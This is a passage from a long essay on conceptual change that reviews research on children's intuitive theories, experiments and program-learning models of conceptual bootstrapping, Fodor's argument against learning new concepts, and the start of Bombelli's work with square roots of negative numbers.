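The last three are indistinguishable from zero. The result for working memory is some evidence against the restructuring view, because working memory should be among the best predictors if a child had to hold a whole system of ideas in mind to reorganise it. Shifting and inhibition are more useful for switching between an old idea and a new one, which a learner could do one case at a time. But this evidence is tentative, because it comes from a single test of working memory in fairly young children.

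An earlier training study, which Tardiff and colleagues summarise, is better evidence that executive function helps to build the theory, because it measured what children gained from teaching. Vocabulary predicted how many isolated facts about animals they learned, but shifting and inhibition did not. For progress towards the new biology it was the other way round. There is also a striking finding about adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that impairs general intelligence but largely spares language and the learning of facts. They know a great deal about animals, yet do no better than six-year-olds when asked what is alive. Accumulating facts evidently does not produce the new concepts by itself. (These adults also have weak executive function, but they differ from other people in too many ways for anyone to put the result down to that alone.)

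A child needs inhibition because the same mind holds both the old idea and the new one. A group might get the same benefit from a newcomer who never held the old idea, and these studies give no evidence against this.

### Old ideas survive beside the new ones

An old concept may persist after restructuring. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) investigated this possibility in *Ghosts of Theories Past*. In their fuller study the next year, which Scientific American describes, 150 college students judged 200 scientific statements as true or false. Some statements, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth", fitted both science and childhood intuition. Others, such as "the Earth revolves around the sun", used the same relation but fitted only one of the two. The students were slower and less accurate on the second kind. Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction* quotes Shtulman's conclusion that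 scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than replace" first intuitions.

Shtulman later compared 104 adults with an average age of about 20 and 48 with an average age of 65, and found that intuitive theories in ten domains, including matter and heat, persisted more than four decades after people had learned the scientific ones. When undergraduates have to answer quickly, they tend to classify moving things as alive and plants as not alive, as preschoolers do. *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* reports that people with Alzheimer's disease make the same errors even when they have plenty of time. The pattern also appears in adults' judgments about weight and density. They readily judge that a wooden ball is more likely to float than a lead ball of the same size, but they take longer if the wooden ball is large and the lead one small.

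A slow answer could come from a habit of linking "big" with "sinks" rather than from a whole childhood theory that has survived. Either way, these results suggest that learners add a second set of concepts and gradually get better at choosing between the two. They count against the view that learners take their old concepts apart and rebuild them, which is harder to do in small steps. The results also mean that a judgement check is less secure than it looks, since someone who has understood density for decades may still get a step about floating wrong when hurried.

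### Coherent theories or separate pieces

The evidence so far has come mainly from researchers who think that children hold theories. The physicist and education researcher Andrea diSessa holds that children often have no theory to replace. He thinks intuitive physics consists of many small "knowledge pieces", each drawn from everyday experience, and that any given situation brings only some of them to mind. Wittmann, in *Using resource graphs to represent conceptual change*, gives the example of "closer means stronger". This piece correctly explains why a fire feels hotter up close, but many people also use it to explain summer, which they wrongly attribute to the Earth being nearer the sun. The student has to learn where the piece applies rather than replace it, because the piece itself is not an error.

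Learning then mostly means connecting pieces differently. A student might apply the idea of "dying away" to the ring of a bell and a box sliding to a halt, and then to an ideal wave on a string, which does not die away. Students also wrongly expect a harder flick of the hand to send a wave along the string faster, as it would a ball. A teacher can address these expectations separately. DiSessa and Bruce Sherin also complain that the other side's accounts of conceptual change often fail to define the "concept" that is supposed to be changing.

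This would fit the stepwise view, because a person could check each new connection in its own context. But Wittmann's evidence about waves is ambiguous. Students gave odd answers to a series of seemingly unrelated questions, and the answers made sense if the students were thinking of a wave as an object. If the same few pieces appear together in question after question, it is hard to say how they differ from a small theory. Wittmann also allows for "wholesale" change, as well as incremental change.

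Those who argue that children hold coherent theories rely on consistency within each child. Carey reports that children's answers agree strikingly across tasks as different as sorting things into matter and non-matter, ordering objects by weight or density, and measuring their volume. In biology, where the agreement has been measured, it is less impressive. Zaitchik and colleagues found correlations of 0.54 to 0.64 between interviews about life, death and body parts. Adjusting for age and vocabulary reduced these to 0.45 for life and body parts, 0.26 for death and body parts, and 0.14 for life and death, which could be chance. In a later study by Tardiff and colleagues, after similar adjustments, life and death correlated at 0.35, and life and body parts at only 0.14. If the three topics belonged to one tightly connected theory, the weak correlation should not move from one pair to another.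 Children's ideas about biology therefore seem more loosely connected than a scientist's theory, though more organised than a collection of separate pieces.

Even on the theory view, a child could hold several theories of heat at once. *Family Conversations About Heat and Temperature* raises the possibility that a child has one coherent account of why the air gets warmer and another of how liquids heat up and cool down. The child's ideas could then be consistent within each topic but quite inconsistent across topics, and the size of a "piece" would be a matter of degree.

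Correlations at a single moment cannot settle this, because a child who is generally ahead will do well on everything. A better test is to teach one idea and see what else changes. Zaitchik and colleagues cite lessons that focused on the functions of the internal organs, not on death. As a connected theory predicts, the lessons improved children's understanding of death as much as their understanding of the organs. For matter, the same test would be to teach pupils that a grain of rice has weight, then ask them about Styrofoam crumbs and whether air is matter. If diSessa is right, the lesson should carry over to other small grains on a scale and not much further, and a pupil who passes with the scale in view may fail when holding the crumb. If Carey is right, pupils who really accept the point about rice should start to change their answers about air too, even though no one has mentioned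 it.

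## Experiments and computer models of learning by storing and reusing ideas

Smith ordered her lessons so that a pupil who had accepted that a grain of rice weighs something could use that idea in the next lesson. How much the order matters is hard to measure in class, because children bring so many other ideas with them. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023) measured it in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, using a concept small enough to write as a formula.

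### The same evidence in a different order

Adults watched animations in which a "magic egg" ran into a stick and changed its length. The eggs had up to three stripes and up to three spots, and the sticks had up to three segments. Participants had to work out the rule, which was:

> new length = stripes × old length − spots

Each person saw three collisions, wrote down a guess at the rule, and predicted what would happen with eight new pairs of egg and stick. They then saw three more collisions, revised their guess to cover all six, and made predictions for the same eight pairs again. A summary of every collision stayed on the screen until the end, so nobody had to remember the evidence.

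The first experiment divided 165 people into three groups. The first group saw three collisions with eggs that had stripes but no spots, then three with eggs that had both. The second group saw the same two sets of collisions in the opposite order. The third group also started with eggs that had only stripes, but then saw eggs with exactly one stripe and varying numbers of spots. The second experiment repeated this with 165 new people and with stripes and spots swapped. The third and fourth experiments, with 120 people each, compared the third group's order with its reverse. The table combines each experiment with its repeat and names the features as in the original version.

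| Order of the collisions | People | Correct predictions after all six | Wrote the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes only, then both features | 107 | 44.7% | 37.8% |
| Both features, then stripes only | 117 | 22.6% | 6% |
| Stripes only, then spots (experiments 1 and 2) | 106 | 41.7% | 24.5% |
| Stripes only, then spots (experiments 3 and 4) | 114 | 44.0% | 25.4% |
| Spots, then stripes only (experiments 3 and 4) | 126 | 35.2% | 8.7% |

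Random guessing would get about 6 per cent of the predictions right. The groups in the top two rows ended up with the same evidence, but people who began with stripes only were six times as likely to write the true rule. For the first experiment alone, *Powering up causal generalization* (Zhao, Bramley and Lucas, 2022) reports that 39.3 per cent of them wrote it, compared with none of the other group. Most people never found the rule, even in the helpful order.

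The difference came from how people interpreted the first three collisions. Of those who started with stripes only, 40.2 per cent worked out that one feature multiplies the length, and 79 per cent of these went on to find the full rule. Of those who started with both features, 89 per cent wrote complicated rules, such as one with separate cases for more stripes than spots, fewer stripes than spots, and equal numbers. When the simple collisions arrived, half of the people with complicated rules kept them or added to them. Only 24.8 per cent of everyone who started with both features then noticed the multiplication, compared with 40.2 per cent of those who saw the same simple collisions first. People who started with both features seem to have used the simple collisions to patch the idea they already had.

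Collisions with only one stripe don't show where the brackets go. Both "stripes × length − spots" and "stripes × (length − spots)" fit everything that people in the stripes-then-spots order saw, but the two rules give different results (5 and 4) when an egg with two stripes and one spot hits a three-segment stick. In the first two experiments, about a quarter of these people wrote the rule without brackets, and only one person wrote it with them. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that someone who has already stored "stripes × length" as a single unit subtracts the spots from it.

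That explains only part of the result. If it explained everything, most people who met spots first would have packaged "length − spots" in brackets and then multiplied it, but only five of them did. They did write the original rule less often, as the last row of the table shows. People apparently like to add and subtract finished pieces, whichever piece they met first. They could also scroll back, so some may have chosen their own order.

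### How a stored part brings the whole within reach

Zhao and colleagues built a computer model that searches for formulas. It starts with the numbers of stripes, spots and segments, the integers from 0 to 3, and addition, subtraction and multiplication. It composes a formula from these and checks it against the collisions so far. If the formula fits them all, the model stores it, along with its parts, in a library. The model can then use the stored formula as a single building block, however complicated it is.

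Here are four made-up collisions for a learner who can only try formulas with one operation:

| | Stripes | Spots | Old length | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Seven building blocks and three operations give 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 formulas, and none of them fits all four collisions. Only "stripes × length" fits both A and B. If the learner stores it as P, there are eight building blocks, which give 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 formulas. One of these is P − spots, which correctly gives 6, 3, 5 and 4. The learner has then tried at most 339 formulas, whereas without a library it would have to search the 6,174 formulas with two operations.

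A learner who starts with C and D does worse. The only one-operation formula that fits both is "length + 2", which is wrong. If the learner stores it and then looks at all four collisions, none of the formulas the learner can reach fits them.

The real model can search two levels deep, but the version that best matched people did so about 400 times less often than it searched one level deep. It also favours whatever has worked before. Let C be the number of entries in the library, N the number of different formulas among them, and m the number of times that one particular formula occurs. Two settings, a and d, control how readily the model reuses what it has:

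> chance of composing something new = (a + N × d) ÷ (a + C)
> chance of picking that formula when reusing = (m − d) ÷ (C − N × d)

With a = 1, d = 0.5 and ten entries of five different kinds, the model composes something new about a third of the time. When it reuses an entry, a formula stored four times has a 47 per cent chance of being picked, and a formula stored once has a 7 per cent chance.

Models without a library did not reproduce the effect of order. In the 2022 comparison, a shallow search could not build on the first three collisions, while a deeper search did too well in the unhelpful order because it could generate the whole rule directly. The best-matching model in the later study combined a library with some rereading of earlier collisions. Tano, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a more flexible Language of Thought*, also found that people quickly compile expressions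 into new symbols, changing the stock of symbols they use to identify concepts.

Anyone who can do arithmetic can check each step of the search, so this is a case of small checkable steps reaching something a learner could not have reached in a single step. It is a modest case because the participants already understood multiplication. Whether a concept composed from old parts is new at all is a separate dispute. The search also succeeds only because "stripes × length" is useful by itself, before the learner has found the full rule.

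Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models* that all conceptual innovation happens through small random changes that people keep if they help. They compare this to natural selection, which cannot preserve a partial eye just because a complete one would be useful later. The eye probably began as a layer of light-sensitive cells that was already useful. If Bramley and colleagues are right, a concept whose parts are useless until they are all in place would be very hard to find. Weight and matter may be such a case, if a child needs each concept to improve the other. Smith's drawings help because pupils can use "dots per box" to predict what floats before they understand density.

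### Deciding what to store

Programs that build their own libraries are older than the egg experiments. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of methods for getting computers to write programs, describes search without a library as "amnesiac" because nothing learned from one problem carries over to the next. Ellis and colleagues' *DreamCoder* (2020) describes the best-known alternative, a program that alternates between solving problems with its current library and searching the solutions for recurring pieces to add. Each new library builds on concepts from earlier rounds.

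DreamCoder adds a piece if this makes everything shorter overall. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026), which applies the same principle to descriptions of events, gives the quantity to minimise as:

> cost of the library + total cost of all programs written with it

Suppose a five-symbol expression occurs in four programs. Writing it out each time takes 20 symbols. Giving it a one-symbol name takes ten, six for the definition and four for the uses. A clerk could check this sum without knowing what any of the programs do, but would need all four programs. The decision to keep a concept can therefore be checked by rule, but the check is not local in any useful sense, because it depends on all the problems solved so far.

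### A program that learns to count

Counting is a harder test, because the child ends up with a rule that covers far more numbers than anyone has shown the child. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, wrote a program that searches for the meaning of the number words. Each of its hypotheses is itself a small program that takes a set of objects and returns a word. The building blocks include:

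- tests for sets of exactly one, two or three objects
- operations that select an object, remove objects or combine sets
- "and", "or", "not" and "if"
- the next and previous words in the count list, and a test for whether two words are the same
- recursion, which lets a hypothesis use itself as one of its own steps.

A child who knows only "one" and "two" corresponds to this hypothesis:

> If the set has one object, say "one". If it has two, say "two". Otherwise, give no answer.

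A child who can count corresponds to a hypothesis that is hardly any longer:

> If the set has one object, say "one". Otherwise, take one object away, find the word for what is left, and say the next word.

Given three crackers, the second hypothesis removes two, one at a time, starts at "one" for the cracker that is left, and moves up the list through "two" to "three".

The program scores a hypothesis by multiplying its probability before any evidence by the probability it gives to the words the learner hears. Short hypotheses start out more probable, and recursive ones carry an extra penalty. With ten number words and the study's typical settings, the score is multiplied by 0.775 for each word the hypothesis gets right, 0.025 for each it gets wrong, and 0.1 for each it gives no answer for, so giving no answer for "five" is better than guessing. Small numbers are also the most common in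 speech to children, so the program learns "one", "two" and "three" separately, much as children do, before it switches to the recursive hypothesis.

The penalty on recursion is a factor of about 70 billion. About a dozen correct uses of words that the program's current hypothesis does not cover are enough to cancel it, because each one favors the recursive hypothesis over the current one by a factor of 7.75 (0.775 ÷ 0.1). Piantadosi and colleagues chose the size of the penalty, so the model cannot predict when children will adopt the recursive hypothesis. Without any penalty, the program adopts it roughly as soon as it has learned "one", which children do not do. The program still learns in a childlike pattern across a very wide range of penalties.

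This partly answers Rips, who objected that a child's evidence fits a circular list of numbers just as well. The program can express a circular list, and it learned one when Piantadosi and colleagues labelled sets of six objects "one" and sets of seven "two". Given ordinary number words, it does not learn a circular rule, because such a rule is longer and is wrong about large sets. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that this answer depends partly on their choice of building blocks. They left out any ready-made operation for counting in circles, on the grounds that young children show no sign of having one.

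None of the building blocks means "one more than n", but combinations of them can express it from the start. Learning therefore raises the ranking of a hypothesis that the program could always have expressed. The program also doesn't build on earlier discoveries. Having a hypothesis for "one" and "two" doesn't help it find the next hypothesis, and examples of "one", "two" and "three" alone would never lead it to recursion. *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, by Das, Cheyette and colleagues, cites an intervention study against models of this type. In that study, extra counting practice with these small numbers sped up the leap in children.

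### Extending a language or adding a dimension

Das and colleagues published a model in 2026. They object that earlier programs, including DreamCoder, start with everything needed to express the final system. Their learner detects Carey's analogy between the next word and one more object. Recording this pattern once takes less memory than recording separate meanings for "one", "two" and "three". The learner then adds a new kind of symbol that means only "one more than the previous symbol" and is not tied to a mental picture of a set.

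This model is much closer to Carey's bootstrapping, but it chooses from 75 candidate languages that include the finished number system. It shows why a learner would adopt the new language at a certain point, but not how a learner could write it. Das and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, apply a similar idea to how people understand one another. They treat a theory of other minds as a small programming language, and a change of theory as a change in the language. Their example language, memo, has statements such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". Removing "thinks" and "observes" leaves memo-junior, which can still state that Zoe knows where Ali is, but not that she is mistaken about it. In a standard test, a child finds a pencil in a sweet box and must predict what a friend outside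 will expect to find there. The closest program in memo-junior predicts "a pencil", the answer three-year-olds usually give.

Memo is demonstrably and strictly more expressive than memo-junior, because every memo-junior program is also a memo program, but some memo programs can't be translated into memo-junior. Chandra and colleagues only suggest how a child might come to add "thinks". They propose that children might compare candidate languages by how well each predicts behaviour, and that the candidates might come from speech or from a search like DreamCoder's, but they do not build such a learner.

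Concepts can also be dimensions of a space. In *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025), an experience is a point, and a thinker's concepts cover only some of the directions in which points can differ. Suppose the thinker has only the horizontal direction and encounters the points (3, 4) and (1, 2). It cannot represent the heights 4 and 2, so the error is 4² + 2² = 20. Adding the vertical dimension removes this error but carries a fixed penalty, as every dimension does, so it is worth adding if the penalty is below 20.

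Amornbunchornvej proves that a new dimension is never worth adding if it is at right angles to all of the leftover error. In this model, new concepts have to come from failures of the old ones. But the thinker can add to the error by imagining experiences. In one example, a single point leaves an error of 4, too small to justify a new dimension, and imagining the same point twice more raises the error to 12, which is enough. By that rule, someone who repeatedly imagined a fluke would end up with a concept for it. The larger space also exists from the start, like the fixed universe of concepts in Bozdag and De Benedetto's networks. Amornbunchornvej presents the results as conditions that this kind of growth must meet, not as a description of human thought.

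### A mind or a notebook

In the egg experiments and in DreamCoder, small steps add up because something persists from one step to the next, but it has to be the right thing. Everyone in the egg experiments had the evidence on the screen throughout, but this did little to help the people who saw the complicated collisions first. They lacked the intermediate conclusion that stripes multiply.

A conclusion like that is short enough to write down and give to someone else. In the made-up example, a second learner who received the note "P = stripes × length" could find P − spots among the 192 formulas without having worked out P. The library in these computer models is a list, and the arithmetic allows one process to use an entry that another wrote. The egg experiments did not test whether people can use each other's conclusions, since each participant worked alone. This would be easy to test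 by giving one person's conclusion from the first three collisions to someone who sees only the last three.

A reader has to understand a note to use it, and "multiply" is an easy word for adults. The reader also has to know when to use the note. In Zhao and colleagues' model, this knowledge is a count of how often each formula has been useful, which could go in the notebook too. DreamCoder instead retrains a neural network after each round to suggest which library entries suit a given problem. Someone could copy that network to another machine, but could not write its advice down as a list of notes. If human experts choose among their ideas in a similar way, a newcomer could have a notebook of all their concepts and still not know which one to try.

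Starting from somebody else's notes might even be an advantage, because the newcomer would not have spent ten minutes defending a complicated rule. But a newcomer can pick up mistakes from notes as easily as good ideas. Someone who received "length + 2" would start with the same wrong idea as its author, and would have no reason to doubt it unless the notes also included collision A.

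## The argument that learning cannot add a concept

The people in the egg experiments already understood multiplication, and Piantadosi's counting program could express the rule for counting before it received any examples. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that all learning is like this. If he was right, nobody has ever learned a concept they could not already express, and a chain of reasoning steps could not produce one either.

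Fodor first published the argument in 1975. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. People learn a concept by forming hypotheses about it and testing them against evidence.
2. To test a hypothesis, a learner must be able to state it in thought.
3. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts that the learner already has.
4. So nobody can learn a concept that they could not already express in the concepts they had.

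Suppose an experimenter calls a shape a "dax" if it is small or red. Adults can work out this rule because they already have the concepts "small", "red" and "or". The evidence makes them more confident in one combination of these concepts and less confident in others, but they could form every combination from the start. A pupil whose idea of heaviness does not distinguish weight from density cannot form the hypothesis that steel is denser than wood, and watching more logs float will not change that.

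Rule and Piantadosi (2025) point out in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* that the argument applies equally to a neural network. Training changes the strengths of the network's connections, but the network's design determines in advance which strengths are possible. The argument therefore does not assume that people think in something like sentences.

Fodor accepted that a person might gain a concept from something like a knock on the head or brain surgery. He did not count this as learning, because the person's evidence would not explain why they gained that concept rather than another.

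### Expressive power and word-sized concepts

Fodor's 1975 claim about expressive power is compatible with a small innate stock of ideas, since a few dozen ideas can yield millions of combinations. In 1981 he added a claim about word-sized concepts, which is much harder to believe. "Purple accordion" combines two concepts, but Fodor argued that "carburettor" and nearly every other single-word concept have no parts. His evidence was that attempts to define ordinary words keep failing. For instance, "to paint" can't be defined simply as "to cover with paint", because a child who knocks over a tin of paint covers the floor with paint but doesn't paint it. If these concepts have no parts, nobody can build them from earlier ones, so they must be innate, and experience only triggers them. The English Wiktionary has more than 1.4 million entries, so the innate stock would have to be very large,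 and Fodor himself wrote, "I am not convinced myself."

By 2008 he had decided he did not need the claim about words. He now argued that nobody can learn even the concept "green or triangular", because anyone who tests whether certain things are green or triangular is already using it.

The claim about word-sized concepts is easier to reject than the claim about expressive power. Failed attempts to define a concept show at most that it has no parts that are themselves familiar concepts. Rule and Piantadosi compare a concept to a computer file, which consists of bits but not of smaller files. This comparison does not answer the claim about expressive power, which would have to be false for a chain of reasoning to produce a new concept.

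### The translation dilemma

Lance Rips and Susan Hespos made a similar argument against Carey in a commentary printed with her *Précis*. Carey's account requires bootstrapping to produce concepts that can't be translated into the old ones. She also holds that a mind can compute each step, and that the process starts from concepts that already have a meaning. Rips and Hespos question how all of these claims can be true, since a computation that produces the new concepts from the old ones seems to show how to translate between them. Carey could say that children mature into the new concepts without computing anything, but then psychology could explain little about the most interesting cases. Rips and Hespos would rather give up the claim that translation is impossible, and they think the break between old and new concepts becomes less convincing as Carey explains the steps more carefully.

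The same problem arises for chains of reasoning. If a checker who has only the old concepts can verify every step, the chain looks like a translation, and the checker could have stated its last line at the beginning. Otherwise, the chain may contain something new, but this checker cannot confirm that the reasoning is sound.

In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, Carey accepts that some function leads from the old concepts to the new ones but denies that it is a translation. Translating means restating something in a language one already has, as when an English speaker turns "Je suis heureux" into "I am happy". She describes bootstrapping as "language construction, not translation".

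Carey is right that a complete description of a change differs from a translation. An engineer can write exact instructions for adding a chip to a pocket calculator so that it computes square roots, but nobody can type those instructions on the calculator's own keys. A psychologist who understands density could describe every change in a child's mind, and the child might still be unable to state any of it. Rips and Hespos therefore infer too quickly that a complete description provides a translation. But Carey's reply does not help someone who wants the child, or anyone else with the child's concepts, to check the steps. Adding a chip is also closer to brain surgery than to learning, so Carey still needs an example of learning that does not consist of testing hypotheses.

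### Learning without testing hypotheses

Carey's *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* answers a 2014 objection to her evidence from the philosopher Georges Rey. Rey distinguishes "manifest" concepts, which a person can use now, from concepts a person "possesses" because they could become manifest. He argues that Carey's experiments show only that children's manifest concepts change, while expressive power depends on the concepts they possess. Carey replies that possession in this sense is "unproblematic, but empty", since everyone agrees that a person who ends up with a concept had the potential to get it.

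Her main example of learning without hypotheses is the indigo bunting, a migratory bird. It has to learn which part of the night sky is north, because the star nearest the pole changes over thousands of years. Nestlings watch the sky turn and store the pattern of stars around the centre of rotation, without choosing that point from a list of candidates. When experimenters raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky turned around a different point, the birds later navigated by that point. A defender of Fodor can reply that the bird has "north" built in and learns only where to look for it.

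A person who sees a kangaroo for the first time can immediately form a concept of that kind of animal. This concept differs from the phrase "the same kind as that one", which uses only old concepts. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf illustrates the difference with someone who thinks of a sandwich only as "the thing I had for lunch". That person can coin a symbol for that kind of food and still use it to think about sandwiches on a day when lunch is pizza. This is a good example of a concept that the old ones do not define. But its new content comes from seeing a sandwich rather than from reasoning. A chain of checked steps could include such a move only if the checker could see the sandwich too.

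Carey also describes a parrot named Alex, whom Irene Pepperberg trained for over 30 years. Alex could say how many things were in a set of up to six, and could name the digits 1 to 6. Pepperberg taught him names for the digits 7 and 8, and then that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 is bigger than 7. Nobody had used the new names for a set of things in front of him. When he first saw seven objects and was asked "how many?", he gave his word for seven. At the first set of eight, he said "seven" and then corrected himself. Later, he was shown three sets of blocks and asked the colour of the set with seven or eight. He was right 11 times out of 12.

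Alex had no feedback on these answers, and everything he had learned was consistent with "seven" meaning twenty. So he does not seem to have confirmed a hypothesis about "seven" in the way Fodor describes. It is less clear that he gained a new concept. The evidence comes from one bird and a small number of trials, and nobody knows how precisely he could tell quantities apart beforehand. He may have attached the new words to amounts he could already represent.

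The evidence about children has a similar gap. Carey acknowledges that researchers don't yet know what logic infants are born with. If that logic were strong enough to define the whole numbers, she would withdraw the claim that learning to count adds expressive power. Her studies would then show how children become able to use arithmetic, which she says is her real concern.

### The charge of circularity

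Rey also objects to the analogy that Carey considers central to learning to count. He argues that a child must already have the idea of "one more than" to notice that the next number word goes with one more object, and this is the idea the child is supposed to be learning.

Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, recount the philosopher Jacob Beck's reply that a child can follow a procedure without representing it. On this view, the child gets the general idea of "one more than" from comparing small sets and does not need that idea in order to compare them. This is plausible, since people also speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. But it is a problem for local checking. If what justifies the step exists only in how the child's mind works, it is not among the step's stated inputs, and another person has no access to it.

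A refinement of Carey's account relies on repeated combination instead. A young child can keep track of three objects and can recite a list of words, but cannot at first use one of these abilities to think about the other. The learner builds a rough model that combines the two, draws conclusions from it, compares them with what the model is meant to represent, repairs the model and starts again. The finished model supports inferences that neither source allowed by itself. Nancy Nersessian, who studies how scientists think, has described how James Clerk Maxwell reached the idea of the electromagnetic field in this way.

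Fodor's defenders can say that a mind able to combine the two abilities could express the combination all along. That may be true of the whole mind, but neither ability was enough to express it before the two were combined. The refinement therefore better explains how people come to use a concept than how they could gain one that was beyond them in principle. It also suits the stepwise view better than Beck's reply does, because a scientist can write down each model and a colleague can see where it fails.

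### Changing what counts as similar

Clatterbuck and Gentry treat a mind's concepts as regions in a space where similar things are close together. They assume that a natural concept has no gaps, so that anything lying on a straight line between two members is also a member. Suppose a learner hears people call some things A and others B:

> A: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1)
> B: (3, 0), (0, 3), (−3, 0), (0, −3)

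B is not a natural concept here, because the point halfway between (3, 0) and (−3, 0) is (0, 0), right in the middle of the As. But the learner can define a new dimension:

> z = x² + y²

Every A now has a z of 1 and every B has a z of 9. If the learner replaces the y dimension with z, a straight line at z = 5 separates the two groups, and both are natural concepts. Clatterbuck and Gentry call two systems incommensurate when the natural concepts of one are not natural in the other.

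They concede that this may be mathematically no different from keeping the old space and using a complicated rule (B is wherever x² + y² is more than 5), which the learner could already have expressed. But the new space changes how the learner thinks later. The points (0, 3) and (0, −3) used to be far apart, and both are now at x = 0, z = 9, so the learner will expect them to be alike in other ways. The learner can also no longer tell them apart. A new set of concepts can therefore express less than the old one in some respects and still be more useful.

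Without the names "A" and "B", the learner in this example would have no reason to look for z. Gary Lupyan and colleagues tested whether meaningless names help people learn. They taught adults to approach one kind of alien and flee from another that looked only slightly different. People who also heard the aliens called "leebish" and "grecious" learned faster and more accurately than people who saw the aliens equally often but heard no names. This supports the idea that a placeholder name can help a learner form a concept before the name means anything, but someone has to supply names that mark a useful distinction.

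### What a language can express and what anyone has written in it

Rule and Piantadosi accept that learning cannot add expressive power, because they think people have no more to gain. Computer scientists call a system universal if it can carry out every possible computation, given enough time and memory. Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are universal, partly because people can learn universal programming languages and reason about what programs will do. If concepts are computations, people can in principle form every concept. Adding "thinks" to memo-junior made new statements possible only because memo-junior was a restricted language.

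Treating concepts as computations is a large assumption. Dividing 12 by 4 is the same computation whether the answer is a density or a price per kilo, so being able to divide does not by itself enable a mind to think about matter. The evidence about programming comes from people with years of education and a written notation, so it does not settle what an infant's mind can express.

Even so, universality is much less of an advantage than it sounds. Here is a language with only three kinds of instruction:

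> Add 1 to a variable.
> Take 1 away from a variable.
> Repeat some lines until a variable reaches 0.

With enough variables and unlimited memory, this language is universal. It has no instruction for adding two numbers, but one can write a program that does it:

> Repeat until b is 0:
> take 1 away from b, then add 1 to a.

If a starts at 3 and b at 2, a ends at 5. Longer programs in the same language could find prime numbers or play chess. In Rey's sense, anyone who has the three instructions already possesses all of these programs, but that doesn't mean anyone has written them. With three variables there are ten possible lines (three that add, three that subtract, three that begin a repeat and one that ends it), so there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 lines. A computer that tried a billion every second would need about 3,000 years to try them all, and would also need a way to recognise a useful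 program.

Naming the addition program does not let the language express anything new. But naming part of an expression can let a mind that handles only short expressions form a longer thought, as storing "stripes × length" did in the egg example. Fodor knew this but set it aside because he was asking about minds with unlimited resources. Rule and Piantadosi consider that a mistake, since no actual learner has unlimited resources.

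They propose to measure possession by degree:

> degree of possession = information in the concept − information the learner still has to get from outside

They illustrate this with word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*, about 587,000 bits of information. One has only a keyboard. The others also have unlabelled buttons that insert parts of the book, and the user must press these buttons in the right order.

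| Word processor | Bits the user must supply | Share of the text it already holds |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | 587,000 | almost none |
| A button for each of 4,850 sentences | 52,400 | 91% |
| A button for each of 19 chapters | 57 | over 99.9% |
| One button for the whole book | almost none | almost all |

(The figure for sentences differs from Rule and Piantadosi's 36,316 because they mistakenly used natural logarithms there instead of base-2 logarithms.) All four programs have the same expressive power, since anyone can type any text on the keyboard, but it would be odd to conclude that they all contain *The Hobbit* equally.

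The measure can also be negative, because someone whose existing ideas are misleading may need more information to reach a concept than the concept itself contains. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that relativity is like this for people who think of space and time as Newton did.

A drawback is that any evidence that makes a hypothesis more probable also makes it easier to select, so gaining that evidence counts as acquiring a little more of the concept. This blurs the distinction between changing beliefs and changing concepts. Rule and Piantadosi welcome that, but they therefore answer Fodor partly by changing what it means to learn a concept.

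### Which kind of newness survives

Fodor's argument succeeds against one ambitious version of the stepwise view. If a person with only the old concepts can understand every line of a chain and judge it sound, then that person could already express the thought in the last line. The thought may be surprising, and the line may contain a convenient new word, but the person could replace that word with a longer phrase.

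A concept can still be new in the sense that the thinker could not previously find it, hold it in mind or use it. Fodor's argument does not rule this out, and a chain of small steps can produce this kind of newness, as the addition program does on a very small scale. It may be the only kind that matters to a pupil trying to understand why logs float. Even if density were equivalent to some enormous combination of the pupil's earlier ideas, knowing that would not help the pupil much.

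A mind might also gain something that no combination of its earlier concepts could express. The closest examples depend on encountering something in the world, or on processes that the learner cannot put into words. If children learn about number or matter in this way, the restructuring view is right about those cases, but researchers cannot tell until they know much more about what infants' existing concepts can express.

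The argument also has less force against rule checks than against judgement checks, because the clerk does not have to understand the symbols. A chain can therefore introduce a placeholder that nobody knows how to express in the old terms. The rules determine whether the placeholder is only an abbreviation or lets people prove things about the old symbols that they could not prove before.

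## New definitions in mathematics where every step can be checked

In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians had a formula for cubic equations that sometimes required the square root of a negative number. They knew of no such root, because any positive or negative number times itself is positive. Rafael Bombelli calculated with these roots anyway and got correct answers that were ordinary numbers. Anyone can check his working line by line, although nobody at the time could say what these roots were.

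### A correct answer by way of impossible numbers

Gerolamo Cardano published the formula in 1545. For an equation of the form x³ = cx + d, it gives:

> x = ∛(d/2 + √e) + ∛(d/2 − √e), where e = (d/2)² − (c/3)³

Bombelli's example, which the online introduction *Dave's Short Course* sets out, is x³ = 15x + 4. Here d/2 is 2 and c/3 is 5, so e is 4 − 125 = −121:

> x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

Cardano had come across this expression by 1539. He knew that 4 solves the equation, since 64 = 60 + 4. He wrote to his rival Niccolò Tartaglia about the difficulty, but Tartaglia did not understand it either. Cardano later wrote that a similar calculation of his own was as subtle as it was useless.

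Bombelli wrote down rules for multiplying the new roots. Huffman, in *Mathematical Treasure*, translates eight of them, one of which amounts to √−1 × √−1 = −1. With these rules and ordinary algebra:

> (2 + √−1)² = 4 + 4√−1 − 1 = 3 + 4√−1
> (2 + √−1)³ = (3 + 4√−1) × (2 + √−1) = 6 + 11√−1 − 4 = 2 + 11√−1

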